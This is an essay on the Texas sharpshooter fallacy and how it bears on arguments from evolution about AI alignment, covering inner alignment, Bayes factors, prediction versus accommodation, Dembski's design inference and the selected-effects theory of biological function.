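# Whether evolution and AI training aimed at the goals their products have, or the target was drawn afterwards

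## The sharpshooter fallacy and the claims about evolution and training

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is the error of treating a match as evidence of aim when the target was chosen after the shot landed. It is also called the Texas Gunslinger fallacy or "painting the target around the arrow". Epidemiologists and statisticians warn against it most often, but it also bears on a dispute about how minds come to have goals. Natural selection produced human beings, who want food, children, company and the esteem of their neighbours. AI training produces programs that increasingly behave as if they want things. Observers judge whether these processes succeeded at producing agents with some particular goal, and draw lessons about how hard it will be to build AI that pursues what its makers intend. Those lessons depend heavily on how the observers chose the goal they use as their standard.

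### The barn story

In the usual telling, a Texan fires his rifle at random into the side of a barn, paints a target around each bullet hole, and then invites the neighbours over. They think nobody could hit every target dead centre by luck, so they declare him the greatest marksman in the state. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes this version, by William Thompson, a writer on forensic DNA evidence, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*. In Fallacy Files' *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*, the Texan instead shoots many times and paints one bullseye where the holes cluster, which also gets rid of his stray shots.

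That second version suits the work of epidemiologists, who gave the fallacy its name. One of them, Seymour Grufferman, coined the term "Texas sharpshooter effect". Epidemiologists regularly hear from people who have noticed an alarming number of cancer cases in their town and want to know the cause. Often the cases have no common cause. As Fallacy Files explains, chance alone produces clusters, and a real cluster may have a different cause from the one people suspect. For instance, cases of a contagious disease cluster around a carrier. A cluster can suggest a hypothesis, but researchers still have to test it.

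The idea predates the story of the Texas sharpshooter. John Venn, the English logician known for the Venn diagram, told a similar story in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, the earliest key reference that Wagenmakers could find, and kept it almost word for word in the 1888 edition. In Venn's story, a man shows surprised spectators a small chalk target on a door, with a bullet hole through its centre, and tells them he fired the shot from a hundred yards with an old gun made for shooting birds. This is true, but he doesn't tell them that he was aiming at the barn door in general and chalked the target around the hole afterwards.

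Venn wrote that the error comes from choosing the class to which we refer an event after it has happened, and then carrying our surprise back to an imagined moment beforehand. He thought a class chosen afterwards need not lead to error if we choose it with care. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines a shot that flies into a regiment and strikes one soldier. The soldier is astonished that it hit him, a friend is a little surprised, and a stranger sees nothing remarkable. None of them had predicted the shot, but each judged it by a division of mankind they already had, such as "me and everyone else" or "my friends and everyone else". Venn did not claim that such surprise is always justified, but the soldier's division existed before the shot, unlike the chalk circle in the joke.

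Post-hoc target selection means choosing which goal counts as success after seeing the outcome. An independent specification is a description of the goal based on something other than the outcome being judged.

The story is also told with arrows. In Rabbi Seymour Rossel's version, a prince who believes himself the finest archer in the world finds a barn covered in targets, each with an arrow dead centre. The archer is a small boy, who shoots at the wall and then paints the rings around his arrows. Cicero, in 44 BC, made a different point about archery, that a man who shoots at a mark all day will sometimes hit it. Wagenmakers distinguishes the two cases. Cicero's archer draws his target first, so he needs a great many arrows and an audience that forgets the misses. The sharpshooter needs only one shot, because he paints the target afterwards. People who argue about evolution can make either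 mistake. They can read a goal off a single species, or they can name a goal in advance and search through millions of species until one fits.

### The terms, with a restaurant

An optimising process repeatedly keeps what scores higher on some measure, called its outer objective. Natural selection is one example. Organisms differ and pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and variants that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common. The measure is inclusive genetic fitness ("fitness" for short), an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, including through its effects on relatives.

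Engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The training program scores the network's output with a number called the loss, which is high when the output is bad. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process. Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

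Natural selection and gradient descent have no intentions, although the engineers do. Saying that either process "aimed" at a goal can therefore mean only that it tends to produce agents with that goal, and would probably have done so even if various accidents along the way had gone differently.

The remaining terms are easier to understand with an example. A restaurant owner cares only that plates come back empty. She could work like natural selection by hiring twenty cooks, dismissing the ten whose plates come back fullest, having the rest train the newcomers, and repeating the process. Or she could work more like gradient descent by keeping one cook and correcting his habits slightly after every service so that more plates come back empty. Either way, empty plates are the outer objective, the counterpart of fitness in nature.

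Suppose the customers are farm labourers, who reliably finish anything with enough butter in it. After some years the cook loves butter for its own sake and never thinks about whether the plates come back empty. Butter is then a proxy, something that accompanied the outer objective while the agent took shape but may not do so later. Inner alignment is the match between the outer objective and the resulting agent's goals. The cook's inner alignment is poor, but nobody in the restaurant has any reason to notice because the plates are still empty. The owner then moves him to a hospital kitchen, where he still butters everything and the patients send the food back. The move is a distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which an agent took shape and those in which it acts.

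### The argument in four steps

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, gives the usual reason for arguing about AI from evolution. Doomimir, the pessimist, keeps bringing up human evolution because it is the only example we have of an outer optimisation loop that produced a general intelligence inside it.

People draw opposite lessons from human evolution. *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger dynomight, sets out the pessimistic reading. Evolution optimised for reproductive fitness and shaped what feels good to us. We do what feels good, yet we don't maximise our fitness, and birth rates are dropping everywhere. On this reading, evolution failed, and the standard moral is that alignment (getting an intelligent system to pursue a chosen goal) is hard. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that only the fitness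 score matters, and that humans are near an all-time high. Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* grants the failure on fitness but argues that evolution was strikingly successful at making humans pursue social status. The three largely agree about what happened in human history, but disagree about which goal to judge evolution by or how to measure its success.

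The optimistic version of the argument, with G standing for whichever goal its author has in mind, runs as follows:

1. A process produced agents with goal G.
2. G fits the agents well, even in new conditions.
3. So the process is good at producing agents with G.
4. So a similar process can give AI systems the goals we want.

Tyre's post comes close to all four. Tyre argues that natural selection got a concept of social status into human beings, and that they still pursue status in a technological civilisation quite unlike their ancestors' world. The post concludes that natural selection did "a shockingly good job" of aligning many people to status, and that this "seems like good news about alignment". The pessimistic version has the same structure, but with a miss instead of a hit. It is open to the same abuse, because anyone free to choose the target afterwards can always find one that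 the shot missed.

Steps 1 and 2 may well be true, just as the man in Venn's story told no lie. The problem is the word "good" in step 3. Calling a process good at producing agents with G means that it tends to produce them, so someone who had named G beforehand could have counted on getting something close to it. The fit in step 2 supports this claim only if there was some chance of a mismatch.

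A visitor to the restaurant who has never heard about the plates might watch the cook for a week, notice the cook's love of butter, and say that the owner is good at producing cooks who love butter. If the cook had come to love salt, the visitor would have said the same about salt. His description was bound to match the cook because he based it on the cook, so we can learn something about the cook from it but almost nothing about the owner's abilities.

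The phrase "even in new conditions" guards against this only if the goal was named before the conditions changed. The cook still loved butter in the hospital, but that tests the visitor's description only if he settled on butter before the move. If he watched the cook in both kitchens and then named whichever habit had survived, his description could not have failed. Tyre raises this worry in a footnote, suggesting that what we now call social status may be just those parts of ancestral status that carried over across cultures, in which case we drew the target around the arrow.

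This objection shows that step 3 lacks support, not that it is false. Some claims also survive without any target. For example, a bullet hole in a door proves that the gun can pierce wood, wherever the target is painted. After criticism, Tyre retreated to a claim of roughly this kind, that evolution can at least sometimes turn an abstract concept, and not just a set of tastes and sensations, into something people pursue over years. Tyre added that this does not make alignment easy. One clear case is enough to show that evolution can do this, but a claim that it does so reliably would also need some reason to think the case was not a fluke.

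Even if someone repaired step 3 by showing that natural selection was good at producing agents with G, step 4 would still need its own defence, for two reasons.

The comparison depends on evolution and AI training being similar. Natural selection changes genomes, and a genome builds a brain that then learns over a lifetime, whereas gradient descent changes the network's weights directly. That difference may not matter for goals, but someone has to argue that it doesn't. Quintin Pope uses the difference against the pessimists in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. They note that once evolution had built human minds, human capabilities grew far faster than evolution had ever increased them, and they expect a similar explosion, the "sharp left turn", during AI training. Pope replies that the human explosion happened for reasons specific to evolution. He is discussing capabilities,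 not goals, but optimists who use evolution as evidence that gradient descent will go well also need to explain what the two processes have in common.

The other gap is between "G" and "the goals we want". A rifle clamped to a bench may reliably put every bullet through the same knot in the wood, but that doesn't help someone who wants to hit the weathervane. Similarly, the owner's method might produce butter-lovers every time she used it on farm labourers, which wouldn't help her if she needed a cook who cared about his diners' health. AI developers need a way to choose a goal first and then produce it, and a record of reliably producing some other goal is at best indirect evidence that they can do this.

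### Three questions for any such claim

Readers of such a claim can ask who chose the target, when they chose it, and what other results they would have counted as hits.

In the restaurant, the owner's target was empty plates and the visitor's was butter, but only the owner's target helped shape the cook. Developers of an AI system can usually point to an outer objective they wrote down, but nobody wrote one down for natural selection. Any goal people attribute to it comes from an observer, so it is useful to ask what grounds the observer had for choosing that goal. A commenter on Tyre's post asks for a goal that can be identified "on other grounds" than by watching what people in fact pursue, and offers fitness as an example because it can be identified from theory.

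The date of a description matters because nobody can copy it from an outcome that has not happened yet. But a theorist may name a goal long after the animals evolved and still derive it without looking at what they want, which is the care Venn asked for. And a prediction recorded years in advance may be so vague that hardly any outcome could have counted against it.

The last question is about looseness, or how many other outcomes would also have counted as a success. If the visitor had said "rich food" instead of butter, then cream, lard and cheese would all have counted too. The more outcomes an observer would have accepted, the less any one of them reveals about aim, and probability theory makes this relation exact. Cicero's archer is relevant here too, because a long enough search through species or trained models will find something that hits a fixed target, even if nobody has redrawn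 it. This is also the hardest of the three questions to answer honestly, because it depends on reactions that people never had. For example, the visitor who saw butter will insist that salt would not have impressed him.

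## How much a hit proves when the target is chosen afterwards

The visitor who praised the restaurant owner for producing a cook who loved butter would have praised her for many other results. Suppose that twenty habits would have impressed him, and that any cook has a 5% chance of picking up each one by luck, independently of the rest. The chance that a cook has none of the twenty is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%. The visitor therefore has a 64% chance of finding something to praise in a kitchen whose owner has no influence on her cooks at all. With *k* targets, each of which a lucky shot hits with probability *p*, the chance of at least one hit is

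1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each target has a 5% chance of being hit by luck, fourteen targets are enough to make at least one hit more likely than not. The formula applies when hitting one target doesn't change the chance of hitting another. The chance of at least one hit is lower if the targets overlap, as butter and cream do. If one shot can't hit two targets, as with separate patches of a barn wall, the chances add up, so twenty patches that each take up 5% of the wall cover all of it and every shot is a hit.

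Researchers make this mistake with real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a study of how infants' early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, related to later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. The investigators found a number of high correlations, but they had compared so many experiences and traits that chance alone would probably have produced some. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing their threshold by the number of comparisons, *k*. With twenty comparisons, a threshold of 0.25% for each keeps the chance of any false alarm just under 5%. We can't apply this correction to the restaurant visitor because he never wrote down his list, so we don't know *k*.

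The formula is also incomplete, because it gives only the chance of a hit when nobody is aiming. To judge whether somebody was aiming, we need to compare that with the chance of the same hit when somebody is.

### A barn with a hundred squares

The side of a barn is divided into 100 equal squares. A skilled shooter hits the square he aims at 80% of the time, and his other shots land at random among the remaining 99. An unskilled shooter is equally likely to hit any square, wherever he aims. We see one bullet hole, in square 37, and want to know whether the shooter was skilled. The Bayes factor is the probability of that hole if he is skilled divided by its probability if he is unskilled.

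Suppose he named square 37 before he fired. A skilled man would have hit it with probability 0.8 and an unskilled man with probability 0.01, so the Bayes factor for a hit is 80. If we began by thinking that one Texan in ten is skilled, a hit raises the odds from 1:9 to 80:9, or a probability of about 90%. He also took a risk by naming the square, because a miss would have lowered our estimate to about 2%. A miss has probability 0.2 for a skilled man and 0.99 for an unskilled one, a Bayes factor of about 0.2.

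Now suppose he said nothing, and we have no idea which square he meant, so that each has a 1% chance of being the one. A skilled man could have put the hole in square 37 by intending that square and hitting it, or by intending another square and missing:

(0.01 × 0.8) + (0.99 × 0.2/99) = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01

This is the same as the probability for an unskilled man, so the factor is 1 and our estimate stays at one in ten. If he then paints a ring around the hole, and would have painted one wherever the bullet landed, the ring's factor is also 1.

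Between these cases lies one that matters more for arguments about evolution. Suppose there is a wasps' nest on square 37, and the man has complained about wasps all summer. He named no square, but on the strength of the nest we give square 37 a 30% chance of being the one he intended, and divide the other 70% evenly among the rest. The probability that a skilled man's bullet lands there is now

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2/99) ≈ 0.241

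The factor is about 24, enough to raise our estimate from 10% to 73%. It is still 24 if we notice the hole first and the nest afterwards, provided we would have given square 37 the same 30% without seeing the hole. A hit can therefore still be evidence when the target is named afterwards, as long as something independent of the shot points to that target. But once we have seen the hole, we may talk ourselves into a figure we would never otherwise have given. If the 30% is honest, a hole in any other square would have counted slightly against the man's skill, with a factor of about 0.77.

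If *q* is the probability, judged without using the hole as evidence, that the man intended the square he hit, the factor is close to 80*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). It is about 1 when *q* is 1%, about 4 when *q* is 5%, and 80 when we are certain he intended that square.

A hit on a larger target is weaker evidence. If the man had said only that he was aiming at the top row, which has ten squares, a hit anywhere in that row would have a factor of about 8 by the same arithmetic. If he had said he was aiming at half the wall, the factor would be 1.8.

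Now suppose we already know that the man is skilled, but not what he was aiming at. A skilled man's bullet has a 0.01 chance of landing in square 37, and 0.008 of that comes from cases where he was aiming there. If the bullet lands in square 37, there is therefore an 80% chance that it was his target. It is reasonable to infer an aim from a result when we have other grounds for believing in the skill, but we can't then use the same hole to prove the skill. Someone who looks at human beings and infers what natural selection was "aiming" at has assumed that it reliably produces some goal or other, and needs separate evidence for that.

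### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated the closely related question of whether data support a hypothesis more strongly when it wasn't designed to fit them. Predictivists hold that they do. In Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025), a hypothesis predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to, and accommodates them if its author designed it to fit them. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly foretells something surprising cannot have done so by chance, but John Stuart Mill thought such successes served mainly to "impress the ignorant vulgar".

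John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and the support comes from that reason. A mere guess gains nothing by coming first. If a bystander picks square 37 of the barn on a whim before the shot, without knowing what the shooter intends, then *q* is still 1% and a hit there has a factor of 1.

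Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended predictivism, which he traced back to Leibniz. In his best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss. The probability of guessing 99 tosses by luck is about one in 6 × 10^29, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, even if we can't imagine what it is.

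Something similar can happen at the barn. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bystander overheard the shooter's plans, and that otherwise he picked his square at random. Then *q* for his square is about 11%, and a hit there has a factor of nearly 9. Keynes could accept this result, because the early date still counts only as a sign that the bystander may have known something. Marc Lange's variation on the coin example supports that reading. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, we trust both people equally about the hundredth, because anyone can see the pattern.

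Other philosophers went further than Maher and held that data can never support a hypothesis that someone built to fit them. Ronald Giere's reason was that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Deborah Mayo replied with the example of averaging a list of students' SAT scores. We build the claim about the average entirely from the data, yet the data support it about as well as data can support anything, because this procedure would hardly ever produce a false average. The visitor's statement that the cook loves butter is like the average, but his claim about the owner's abilities is not.

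To account for the difference between these two claims, John Worrall divides a theory into a core and free parameters, which are values the core leaves open. For instance, the wave theory of light doesn't by itself fix the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the claim "light is a wave, and sodium light has this wavelength", but only if we have other evidence that light is a wave. They don't support the wave theory itself, because it would have fit a different wavelength equally well.

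In the barn example, the core claim is "this man can hit what he aims at" and the free parameter is which square he aimed at. We use the hole to set the parameter, so it gives us no evidence for the core claim. That is why we reached an 80% chance about the target but a factor of 1 for the skill. "Evolution is good at producing agents with goal G" has the same structure, with G as the free parameter. If we choose G by looking at the agents, the fact that they have G cannot also be evidence that evolution is good at producing them.

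Worrall's test is whether anyone *needed* the data to arrive at the theory. He thinks the order of events and the theorist's biography don't matter. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein produced general relativity, but he apparently didn't need it to construct the theory, so philosophers often count it as a prediction. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher never identifies a scientifically significant way in which time-order counts, and that Maher's view is a less well-formulated version of his own.

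Even if dates don't matter in themselves, scientists care about them. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus discuss a scientist who passes off results she already had as a successful prediction. We regard this as a kind of fraud, although the theory and the data are the same as they would have been without the lie. One explanation, from Peter Lipton, is that people who already know the result tend to fudge their theories to fit it. Chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston learned that some things gain weight when they burn, and saved the theory by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight. Someone predicting an unknown result doesn't know which way to bend the theory. Theorists are poor judges of their own fudging, so it is useful for others to know whether a theorist knew the result in advance.

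Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, make this worry more exact by explaining it as a risk of overfitting. Measurements contain errors, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass close to every point by fitting the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Such a curve tends to do badly on new points. Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the existing data, and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor proposed her theory after seeing part of it and predicted the rest, while Annie Accommodator saw all of it before proposing hers. If we can calculate Akaike's score for both theories, we can choose between them by score, and knowing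 who saw which data first adds nothing. If we can't inspect the theories, or don't know how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to prefer hers.

This seems to me the most useful result in the dispute, and it also applies to claims about aim. If we had a full list of the goals an observer would have accepted, and knew how strong the independent case for each one was, it would not matter when he chose G. We almost never have such a list, and a dated prediction is valuable because it is much easier to check than a list would be.

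Prediction has a weakness too. Dellsén points out that a scientist who has already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to manipulate the data, while someone who builds a hypothesis around existing data does not. An observer who named a goal years ago may likewise be tempted to describe whatever happened as a hit.

### Dembski's specified complexity

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, tried to turn the difference between real and painted targets into a general rule for detecting design. He is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause produced some features of living things. His book *The Design Inference* (1998) starts from the fact that improbability alone proves nothing, since every bullet lands somewhere improbable. He looks for improbable events that also match a "specification", a pattern we can form independently of the event. He later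 called this combination specified complexity.

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober describe the procedure, which Dembski calls the explanatory filter, in *How Not to Detect Design*. If an event was highly probable, we attribute it to a regularity of nature. If it wasn't, we ask whether it was both sufficiently improbable and specified. If it was both, we conclude that it was designed. Otherwise, we attribute it to chance.

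One of Dembski's main examples is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey Democrat whose job was to decide which party was listed first on the ballot, a position that wins votes. He was supposed to choose fairly and claimed to draw lots. Democrats got the top spot in 40 of 41 elections. If the draws were fair, the chance of exactly that split in the Democrats' favor would be about 1 in 54 billion.

Fitelson and colleagues agree that Caputo almost certainly cheated, but think the filter's argument for this is wrong, because it uses only the probability of the result under chance and not its probability under design. Suppose a cheat would put his own party first 95% of the time, giving way occasionally for appearances. He would then produce exactly 40 out of 41 with a probability of about 26%, which makes the result some 14 billion times more probable under cheating than under a fair draw. Any particular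 sequence of 41 results is extremely improbable under a fair draw, but a thoroughly mixed one is no more probable under cheating. Caputo's party and motive, which were public knowledge before anyone counted the ballots, play the same role as the wasps' nest.

Dembski's conditions for a specification are meant to do this job. Roughly, we must have background knowledge that makes no difference to the event's probability if chance produced it but lets us formulate a pattern, and the event must fit that pattern. Fitelson and colleagues object that someone can meet the requirements on the pattern by brute force. If we could write down every possible sequence of 41 Ds and Rs, one of them would match what Caputo did, and we would need no reason to expect that one. I think this is their most damaging objection, because the man with the paint can describe all hundred squares before he fires and pick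 out the right description afterwards. He would then have formulated the pattern without knowing the outcome, but he would have had no reason to expect it.

The filter's threshold for "sufficiently improbable" is also a problem. Dembski knows that somebody wins most lotteries, so he allows for multiple chances with the formula at the start of this section, taking *k* as the number of times that events of the same kind have occurred in the history of the universe. We may reject chance only if the result is below one half. Suppose Jones holds one of 10,000 tickets and wins. If fewer than about 6,900 such lotteries had ever taken place, we would have to conclude that somebody rigged this one, assuming the filter's other conditions hold. If there had been more, we would have to accept chance, even if we had good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin had fixed the draw. As Fitelson and colleagues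 argue, the number of other lotteries hardly matters compared with the evidence about the cousin. It is also unclear which events count as the same kind, such as whether the other lotteries must have sold exactly 10,000 tickets.

In his reply, Dembski calls specifications "a straightforward generalization of Fisher's rejection regions". A rejection region, a term from the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher, is a set of results that counts as grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. On this view, we can reject chance without comparing it with a rival hypothesis. Such a rule does limit false alarms, but rejecting chance whenever the bullet hits square 12 has the same 1% rate of false alarms as rejecting it whenever the bullet hits square 37. Only the wasps give us a reason to prefer 37, because a skilled man's bullet would probably go there. That reason depends on comparing chance with skill,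 which Dembski hoped to avoid.

*A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (Rosenhouse, 2022) quotes Dembski as saying that he has never offered a mathematical proof that living systems are designed, and that design arguments are fallible like other empirical arguments. The objections above apply even if the method isn't treated as a proof. Even weak evidence for design has to be more probable if there was a designer than if there was not, and we can't tell whether it is until somebody says what the designer would have been likely to make.

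The same requirement applies to Dembski's opponents. In *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, Sober (2007) criticises the popular argument that nature's many imperfect adaptations refute intelligent design. An awkwardly built limb is evidence against a designer only if we have some idea of what the designer wanted. In the barn example, a hole in square 12 was strong evidence against the man's skill when he had named square 37, but no evidence when we knew nothing about his intentions. Claims that an optimising process failed therefore also need an independent target.

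### A definition of independent specification

The following definition keeps what survives from these disputes:

> A description of a goal is an independent specification for judging an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, we can reach it from things we have good reason to believe, without using that outcome. Second, those reasons make this goal more likely than its rivals to be what the process tends to produce. Third, the description is definite enough that some possible outcomes would not have fit it.

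The definition asks whether we *can* reach the description without the outcome, whether or not the person who proposed it did. Jarrett Leplin, like Worrall, asks what a theory needed rather than what its author used. He requires a valid deduction of the theory from independently supported assumptions that don't include the observation. Critics have pointed out that the observation can be hidden in a premise that doesn't mention it. The restaurant visitor might say that he had always judged owners by "whatever their cooks end up caring about", which doesn't mention butter but picks it out because the cook loved it. We can check for this by imagining a different outcome and repeating the reasoning. If the same argument would have led to salt had the cook loved salt, the outcome was among the premises.

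A description can also be independent of one outcome but not of another. Even if the visitor named butter before the cook moved to the hospital, the move would test only whether the cook's love of butter lasts. The visitor named butter only because this cook already loved it, so the move would reveal little about the owner.

Butter can still pass. Suppose an economist who has never met the cook knows how the owner chooses her cooks and what farm labourers like to eat, and thinks that people often grow fond of whatever earns them praise. She can work out from this that the restaurant will probably produce butter-lovers, and it doesn't matter whether she does so before the cook is hired or years after he has retired. She and the visitor name the same goal, but only she has given a reason to think that the owner's method would produce it again. How much the cook's love of butter then supports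 her reasoning depends on how specifically that reasoning pointed to butter. If it pointed equally to butter, salt, gravy and lard, then butter had at most a one-in-four chance, and she should claim less credit than if it had pointed to butter alone.

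## What it means for a trait to have been selected for

To specify independently what natural selection tends to produce, biologists need to know which differences between organisms affected how many descendants each one left. A list of the traits that survived isn't enough, because many traits survive without having helped their carriers.

### A sieve full of green balls

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober explains the difference with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes in them. The holes in each disc are smaller than those in the disc above. Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls by size, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest happen to be green.

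Sober says there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness. "Selection of" refers to the things that got through, and "selection for" refers to the property that got them through. Someone who saw only the green layer at the bottom couldn't tell whether the toy sorts by size or by colour. They could find out by adding a small red ball and a large green one. Because the toy sorts by size, the red ball would fall to the bottom and the green one would stay at the top.

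Before shaking the toy, anyone can open it, measure the holes and work out which balls will reach the bottom. Biologists can rarely work out in advance what selection will favour in a forest or a pond. They often have to infer it from the traits that spread, so they may draw the target around the result.

*From Toys to Games* objects to thinking of natural selection as a filter. A filter can only pass or hold back what goes into it, whereas organisms reproduce, and their offspring vary in ways their ancestors didn't. But Sober's distinction doesn't depend on this part of the comparison, because we can still ask which differences affected who had offspring in every generation.

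Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini raise a more serious objection in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argue that if two traits always occur together in a population, there can't be selection for one and not the other, and that a theory of adaptation is therefore impossible. Fodor discusses a version of the toy in which round red marbles pass through round holes. He considers the obvious answer, that a round green marble would also have gone through if there had been one, but points out that this might rest on "a very local law" about a single sieve. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) rejects their argument. The toy shows one reason to do so. Even if the law applies only to that sieve, whether a marble passes through still depends on its shape and not its colour.

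Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini do have a point about evidence. If two traits never come apart, watching the population won't show which of them matters. Fortunately, most traits do come apart sometimes. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for measuring selection on traits that tend to go together, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits them with starting a "cottage industry" of field studies. For two traits, each measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of *r* between them, the method rests on the equations

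*s*₁ = *β*₁ + *rβ*₂  and  *s*₂ = *β*₂ + *rβ*₁

Here *s* is how far selection shifts a trait's average within a generation, when we weight each animal by its number of offspring. *β* is the trait's effect on reproduction when the other trait stays the same. Roughly, *s* measures selection of a trait, and *β* measures selection for it.

Suppose that deep beaks help some finches to crack seeds, so that *β* is 0.5 for depth. The width of the beak makes no difference, so *β* is 0 for width, but deep beaks also tend to be wide, with a correlation of 0.8. Selection then shifts the average depth by 0.5 and the average width by 0.4. A biologist who measured only width would think that it helped the birds. If she measures both, she can solve the equations:

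*β*₁ = (*s*₁ − *rs*₂)/(1 − *r*²) = (0.5 − 0.32)/0.36 = 0.5

The same calculation for width gives zero. If depth and width were perfectly correlated, the calculation would require dividing by zero. This is Fodor's case, and the biologist would have to intervene, perhaps by filing down some of the beaks. Even with a lower correlation, a trait she didn't measure can mislead her. If jaw strength cracks the seeds, and birds with strong jaws also have deep beaks, the equations will attribute its effect to depth.

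### Functions as selected effects

Philosophers have used this kind of history to explain what it means for part of an organism to be *for* something. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have them because they pump blood. So pumping is their function and the noise isn't, even though doctors find it useful.

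Christopher Boorse pointed out that Wright's definition covers too much. In his example, a scientist notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine, but inhales the escaping gas and passes out before he can fix it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, so on Wright's definition letting out gas is its function. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) avoid this by requiring a history of selection. On their view, now called the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in earlier organisms. The break in the hose has no such history, so on this account it has no function.

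Selection for an effect is the clearest sense in which a blind process can have a target. It gives a trait a standard that the trait can fail to meet. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts spread by pumping, so we can call it defective. Past events set this standard, whether or not anyone observed them. A goal can also have a function. If a liking for sugar spread because it led animals to eat energy-rich food, then its function is to get them to eat such food.

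Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to form an exact copy of a living man. On this account, the copy's heart pumps well but has no function, because it has no history. Millikan accepts this, but many of her critics think it shows that function can't depend on ancestry. The case matters little for judging optimising processes, since all the agents they produce have a history.

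A bigger problem is how to describe the target. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in the ponds where its ancestors lived, most of these were edible insects. We could say that the snapping is for catching small dark moving things, or insects, or food. Neander prefers a description close to the features that the frog's eyes and brain respond to, while Millikan prefers one that mentions food. Fodor argued that the history of selection can't determine which description is right, because ancestral frogs that caught one also caught the others. But if somebody flicks lead pellets past the frog and it snaps at them, it succeeds if the target was small dark moving things and fails if the target was food. Anyone who chooses the description after seeing this can therefore decide whether the frog succeeded. Philosophers also dispute whether the target can be described as broadly as fitness.

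On the selected-effects account, a trait can also have been selected for an effect even if selection doesn't reliably produce that trait. Hearts would be for pumping even if the first heart had arisen through a mutation that would almost never happen again. So "this liking was selected for its effect on diet" can be true even if "natural selection is good at producing this liking" is false. Step 3 of the optimistic argument makes the second claim.

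### Noses, spectacles and spandrels

Biologists had worried about invented purposes before philosophers settled on this account. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams called adaptation a "special and onerous concept", to be used only where it is really necessary. A flying fish would die if it didn't fall back into the water, but gravity is enough to explain the fall, so we don't need an adaptation for returning. A fox that walks through deep snow to a henhouse packs down a path that makes its next trip easier, but its paws aren't for packing snow. To show that they were, we would have to find features of the paws that do this job too well for chance or some other function to explain.

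Williams applied the same rule to groups. A herd of deer may outrun its predators because each deer is fast. A biologist who says the herd itself is adapted for speed is claiming that selection between herds shaped it, and needs evidence that the speed of individual deer can't explain.

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused their fellow biologists of ignoring such cautions. They begin with the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space that Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. The spandrels under the main dome came with the arches, and artists then filled each one with a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them.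 Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*, makes the same mistake when he says that our noses were made to carry spectacles.

Gould and Lewontin complain that biologists break an organism up into separate traits and tell an adaptive story about each one. According to them, biologists explain an imperfect-looking trait as a compromise between competing demands, and replace a failed story with another of the same kind. Biologists also often accept a story merely because natural selection could have worked that way, and seldom consider other ways a trait can arise, such as by chance in a small population or as a by-product of how the body grows.

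Gould and Lewontin use David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds as one example. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, and repeated this at ten-day intervals. The residents attacked the dummy fiercely before their mates had laid eggs and much less afterwards. Barash explained that a male gains by driving off rivals only while they can still fertilise his mate. Gould and Lewontin thought he should have tested a more mundane explanation, that the males stopped being fooled after meeting the dummy once or twice. If the attacks had increased after the eggs arrived, someone could presumably have explained this as defence of a valuable nest. In the terms of the last section, we don't know how many results would have counted as hits.

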